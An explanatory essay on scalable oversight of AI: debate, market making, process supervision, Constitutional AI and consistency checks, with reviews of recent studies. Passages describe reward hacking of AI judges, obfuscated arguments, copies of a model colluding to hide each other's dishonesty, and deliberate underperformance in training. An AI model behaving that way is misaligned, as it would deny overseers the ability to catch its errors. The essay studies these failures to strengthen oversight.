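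The set of checks has to be complete, though. If nobody checks whether a summary conveys that the book is a comedy, $A_2$ may leave out the humor to score better on the other checks. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for missing checks, but they leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose a verdict is right only if ten replies are all right, and each reply has an independent 99% chance of being right. The verdict is then right about 90% of the time, and a verdict that depends on ten of *those* verdicts is right only about 37% of the time. In real tasks, errors do less damage when the replies overlap, because a person can notice that two of them conflict.

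Training that stops at $A_1$ is RLHF, which is why Xiong's 2023 overview calls RLHF an RRM without the recursion. "Non-recursive" describes RLHF well, but it is a poor name for half of the taxonomy because the other half also contains methods without recursion.

Xiong also describes OpenAI's Superalignment plan, announced in July 2023, as the repeated version with interpretability and adversarial testing added. OpenAI planned to build many automated alignment researchers of roughly human ability, so that computing power could take over work that people were too few and too slow to do. But alignment research is hard to judge. If a model writes a convincing but wrong safety argument, someone has to catch the error, which is the problem the automated researchers were supposed to solve.

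There was some evidence that AI help makes people better judges. BlueDot mentions a 2022 OpenAI experiment in which AI help made people better at critiquing text. In December 2023 OpenAI trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one to test what happens without better judges. The strong model often did better than the weaker one, but by amounts that varied greatly between tasks. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

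### Sandwiching is a test

Sandwiching, as used in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is a way to test whether an oversight method works before models surpass everyone. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, hence the name. The ordinary people try to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare the results with answers known to be right. Shen and colleagues cite this study but describe sandwiching as handing a difficult task to an expert, which is nearly the reverse.

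Bowman and colleagues tested a method they call a "trivial baseline", in which participants could chat with an unreliable language model while answering questions. The questions came from MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long texts that participants had too little time to read properly. On both sets, participants did substantially better than they had alone, and also better than the model alone. The comparison with the model is more informative, because people who simply copied its answers would only have matched it, so the participants must have rejected some of its mistakes.

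But a model that makes mistakes is easier to supervise than one whose training has rewarded it for persuading people, and this experiment provides little evidence about the second case. It also tested only one method, chatting with the model. Sandwiching could equally be used to test RRM or debate, so it shouldn't be classed with them as another way of splitting up tasks.

### Grading each step

In process supervision, people judge each step of a solution. Shen and colleagues describe it as dividing a task into subtasks that depend on one another and giving a reward for each. In the study they cite, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a model from the GPT-4 family writes out its solution to a maths problem line by line, without anyone dividing the problem beforehand. People then label the lines as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake.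 They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

A reward model then learned to predict whether each step was right. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities for its steps, so one bad step is enough to make it low. If four steps get 98% each and a fifth gets 10%, the solution scores 9%. Lightman and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each problem, and used the reward model only to choose one. They did no reinforcement learning, although Shen and colleagues present the method as a denser reward during training.

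The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The team also used questions from recent science and maths exams, which the model could not have seen in training:

| How the answer was chosen from 100 solutions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison isn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that varied only the type of label. Their best reward model did the labelling instead of people. Labels on steps still gave better results at every amount of data. One reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a label on the final answer rewards that solution anyway.

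Process supervision made the models more reliable but added human work, because only people could label the steps, whereas a program could check the final answers. It helps people supervise a task that is too hard to judge as a whole, but only if they can judge each step.

Later researchers have mostly tried to judge steps without people, a change that *LeanPRM* (2026) traces. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Six successes in eight attempts suggest that the step is good, but a model can also reach the right answer after a bad step. *LeanPRM* trains a model to judge proofs in ordinary English, using labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, just like a reward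 model for whole answers, and instead uses checks that a program can carry out. Like other verifiable rewards, this works only when somebody can write the check.

### Writing principles instead of labels

People can also write general principles once and leave a model to apply them. Shen and colleagues summarize Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which does this in two phases.

In the first phase, testers write prompts that provoke a model into harmful answers. The model repeatedly criticizes each answer against a written principle and revises it, then trains on the revised answers. In the second phase, the resulting model writes several answers to each provoking prompt, and a model picks the one that best fits the principles. One of Anthropic's principles, for example, is to choose the response most supportive of "life, liberty, and personal security". These choices replace human comparisons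 for harmlessness, but people still compare answers for helpfulness. A reward model learns from both sets of comparisons, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

Dromedary, which Zhiqing Sun and others presented in 2023, uses no reinforcement learning. It starts with a few example prompts and seven rules for generating new ones, including prompts meant to provoke bad answers. The model answers the new prompts while following 16 written principles, which it uses to filter out harmful responses, and the original model is then trained on the results. The answers are rather short, so in a last step a handwritten instruction asks for detailed answers, and the model learns to give them even without the instruction.

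Supervising a model through written principles arguably counts as scalable oversight, because a person can write a principle in a minute and a model can use it to label any number of answers. Judging is also easier than writing in one respect, since the model is given a finished answer and the principle to apply. A model that writes something cruel may well identify the cruelty when asked to look for it.

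But the labels can only be as good as the model's understanding. Suppose the model hasn't learned that two household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed. It recommends mixing them, doesn't flag its answer as harmful, and rates that answer above a vaguer one. Training then reinforces the mistake, even though the principle against causing harm is sound. In RRM a person sees the answer and judges it, whereas in Constitutional AI it's possible that nobody looks at it. BlueDot sees Constitutional AI as a concrete form of RRM in which AI replaces the person instead of assisting them, but concedes that classing it as scalable oversight is "arguable".

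Constitutional AI clearly increases the amount of supervision. It helps people supervise harder tasks only where the model already judges better than they do, and it gives them no way to identify those tasks. Shen and colleagues class reinforcement learning with synthetic feedback, which ranks answers mainly by the size of the model that wrote them, as non-recursive. Written principles are a better guide than model size, but people are no more involved in judging individual answers in Constitutional AI than they are in that method.

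Anthropic's early principles were mostly single instructions, like the one about liberty. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer and gives reasons for its guidance, so that a model can deal with cases no rule covers. This leaves more to the model's judgement, so errors in that judgement matter more.

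## Can debate, market making and consistency checks expose wrong answers?

In Constitutional AI the model criticizes its own answers, so it can easily miss the same mistake twice. Debate instead rewards a second model for finding mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

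In one example of debate, two agents argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of the passport without being prompted. If each of six turns allowed ten possible replies, there would be a million possible debates, but the judge would read only one. That debate is informative because an agent with a better reply would have used it.

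Some questions need far more checking than any judge could do. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

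Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A judge who can only check finished answers can settle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate, even for complex problems.

But these results assume perfect players and a judge who gets the last small question right. With real people and models, debate's success depends largely on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their one experiment, two debaters argued for different readings of a handwritten digit by choosing pixels to show the judge, an image classifier that saw only six. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%. The debaters could pick misleading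 pixels but couldn't fake them, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

### Discussion between copies is a different method

Shen and colleagues describe debate with a human judge, but the first evidence they offer for it, from Yilun Du and others in 2023, uses a different method. Several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise until they agree. No judge picks a winner, and a copy loses nothing by giving in. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish the two methods for this reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Du's results can show that a group of copies answers more accurately than one copy, but not that a weak judge can catch a strong model's mistakes.

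Agreement is also poor evidence that an answer is right when the copies tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer was correct. Under its discussion rules, no group beat its strongest member. Voting barely helped, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. The best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

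### Tests with judges

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. A study by Zachary Kenton and others that year added maths, coding and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and there debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. So part of the earlier gain probably came from debaters quoting the story, which doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't make sense of it.

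Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. They began below 50% partly because the design called for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy going from 51% to 49%. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked better than individual judgment, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

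In the same study, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for results like these. In their experiments, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could run the same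 comparison on a critic before relying on it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the improvement came from a single good critique.

People can also respond to the wrong features of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, include fallacies, or dwell on what the judge had heard first. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the culprit. However, the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, whereas a real opponent could have pointed out the fallacies.

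### Training models to win

None of these three 2026 studies trained the debaters to win, and training is when models learn to exploit a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI as the judge). One Gemini model played both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

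Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward went up while its accuracy went down. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks that need debate nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

In early runs, however, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but also ruled out objections that take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. They cite similar experiments by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

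### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can also make an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose Alice claims that a program is safe and divides the claim into 100 smaller ones. One is false, but finding it would take more computing power than either debater has. Her opponent, Bob, may know that something is wrong and still have only a 1% chance of challenging the right part. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in early experiments with people before anyone had a theory of it.

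*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice then has to pick a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If Bob gives each claim 99%, Alice can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong, because she can't locate the flaw either. Her argument needs all 100 claims to be true, and Bob's estimates allow for one to be false, so she loses.

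An honest Alice with the same kind of argument would lose too. To win, she needs an argument that still holds when the probabilities change slightly, such as a set of overlapping tests that would support the conclusion even if one of them were unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. They prove that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument, and that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using not much more computation than she does. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the July 2026 version corrects. If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it, which is safer than accepting a false claim but of little use to the person asking.

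### Market making, with one question worked through

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger replaced the two debaters with a forecaster and an adversary. The forecaster, $M$, predicts what a human will believe after hearing all the arguments. The adversary, $Adv$, earns a reward for changing that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The human then reads the arguments and gives a final answer.

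Suppose the question is whether Vermeer painted a certain picture.

| Adversary's argument | Forecast that the human will say yes |
|---|---|
| None yet | 70% |
| The sky contains a pigment first sold in the 1930s | 15% |
| A restorer repainted the sky in 1950 | 60% |
| The canvas matches the cloth of a known Vermeer | 80% |
| The signature is slightly crooked | 79% |
| The frame is modern | 80% |

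The forecast has settled, so the human reads everything and puts the probability at 80%. Training then adjusts $M$ to reduce its loss at each step,

$$-p_H\log p_t-(1-p_H)\log(1-p_t)$$

where $p_H$ is the human's final probability and $p_t$ is the forecast at step $t$. The loss is 1.55 for the forecast of 15%, 0.53 for 70%, and 0.50 for 80%, which is the lowest it can be. After many questions, $M$ should forecast about 80% for a picture like this before anyone argues. Developers then throw away the adversary and keep $M$. Hubinger wants the adversary to care only about its current step, because one that plans ahead could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces.

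A settled forecast reflects what would convince the human, which may not be true. If the adversary invented the restorer and the human can't check, the forecast still settles at 80%. Hubinger proposes letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself, so that it could later earn a reward by exposing its own lie. But this works only if the exposure is more persuasive than the lie.

A reply to Hubinger's post raises another objection. Suppose someone needs the sum of a thousand numbers but can add only two at a time. In debate, an opponent disputes the total for one half of the list, then for half of that half, and after about ten steps they reach a sum the human can check. In market making, nobody is assigned to dispute a claimed total for half the list, so the human has no reason to trust it and needs about a thousand arguments. The arguments could include $M$'s own forecasts for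 parts of the sum, but then the human is relying on forecasts that nobody has checked.

Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version without the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, had two copies of the same model play forecaster and adversary, and compared the forecaster's first and last judgements on five sets of questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 points for Qwen models, but for GPT models the average changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 3. The experiment involved no human and no training, and it counted a forecast as settled if the last three values were within 20 points of one another. This experiment tests whether arguments improve a model's answers, which is closer to Du's question than to Hubinger's.

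### Consistency checks

Consistency checks can expose a wrong answer even when nobody knows the right one, because two answers can contradict each other. Shen and colleagues call these checks "proxy tasks". Their example is the men's world record for the 100 metres, which can't get slower. If a model predicts 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2035, at least one prediction is wrong, and a person can see this without being an expert on sprinting. But the check would miss predictions of 5 seconds and then 4, because they are consistent with each other. Shen and colleagues say the method favours precision over recall, meaning it raises few false alarms but misses many errors.

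The example comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Lukas Fluri and others, who looked for contradictions in three areas. They found that a strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, that GPT-4 predicted sports records would get worse as well as better over time, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers *added* a felony to the defendant's record. Each contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The researchers used the checks to test models, not to train them, so the survey stretches the term "alignment" when it lists the checks as a way to align a model.

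Daniel Paleka and others later applied the idea to forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and measured contradictions by how much a trader could profit from them. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader can bet against both at those prices, for 40 cents each. At most one party can win, so at least one bet pays a dollar, and the trader makes at least 20 cents. Paleka and others found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate once the real outcomes were known.

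Consistency is therefore a useful early signal, but it may stop being one if developers train on it. A forecaster that gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite is consistent on those pairs, but its forecasts give no useful information.

### Can people see what a model intends?

Shen and colleagues note that scalable oversight assumes that a model's intentions are visible and that it cooperates with its supervisors. Debate partly relaxes this assumption, since an opponent can expose a dishonest answer. But if the opponent is a copy of the same model, both may avoid exposing each other's dishonest answers.

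In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a company would have to prove before relying on debate to keep an automated AI researcher honest. They argue that debate can limit how often such a system gives bad answers, provided that it "does not deliberately underperform during training". Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so if neither debater ever uses a certain good counterargument, the judge never rewards it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

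Teun van der Weij and others showed in 2024 that prompts or extra training can make a language model do badly on chosen tests while it performs normally on others.

Training can also counteract misalignment. Kenton and colleagues used prompts to make their model misaligned at the start, and training still made it more accurate, more so with debate than without. But a tendency that comes from a prompt may be easier to train away than one that developed during training.

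### Is judging easier than doing?

The survey also lists the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. Proofs written in Lean fit this assumption best, because a computer can check every step of a proof that took years to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof.

No such checker exists for a research plan or a short story. Judging these may take nearly as much skill as writing them, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that debate's success on code and logic may not carry over. Shen and colleagues concede that evaluation can be hard when the answer is only yes or no, but think explanations make it easier than producing the answer. The consultancy result from Carro and colleagues is evidence against relying on this. When a single model argued for the wrong statement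 half the time, judges did no better after reading its explanations than before. Explanations help when the judge can tell good ones from bad ones, and an opponent makes that easier.

### Scalable without being recursive

The survey contrasts "scalable" oversight with "non-recursive" oversight, but a method can be both. Some alignment researchers reserve "recursive oversight" for methods that use weak oversight to build stronger oversight, as IDA and RRM do when one generation of agents helps people supervise the next. Debate doesn't have to work that way, because two equally capable agents can argue from the start, yet LessWrong's page on *Scalable Oversight* lists it alongside IDA.

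"Recursive" also has a narrower meaning in debate research. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate recursive when the agents divide a claim into smaller claims and argue about one of them, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. They contrast this with an earlier protocol without recursion, in which the debater must write out the entire argument in a form people can judge. Consistency checks aren't recursive in either sense. A person writes a rule once, such as "records never get slower", and it applies to a forecaster of any ability.
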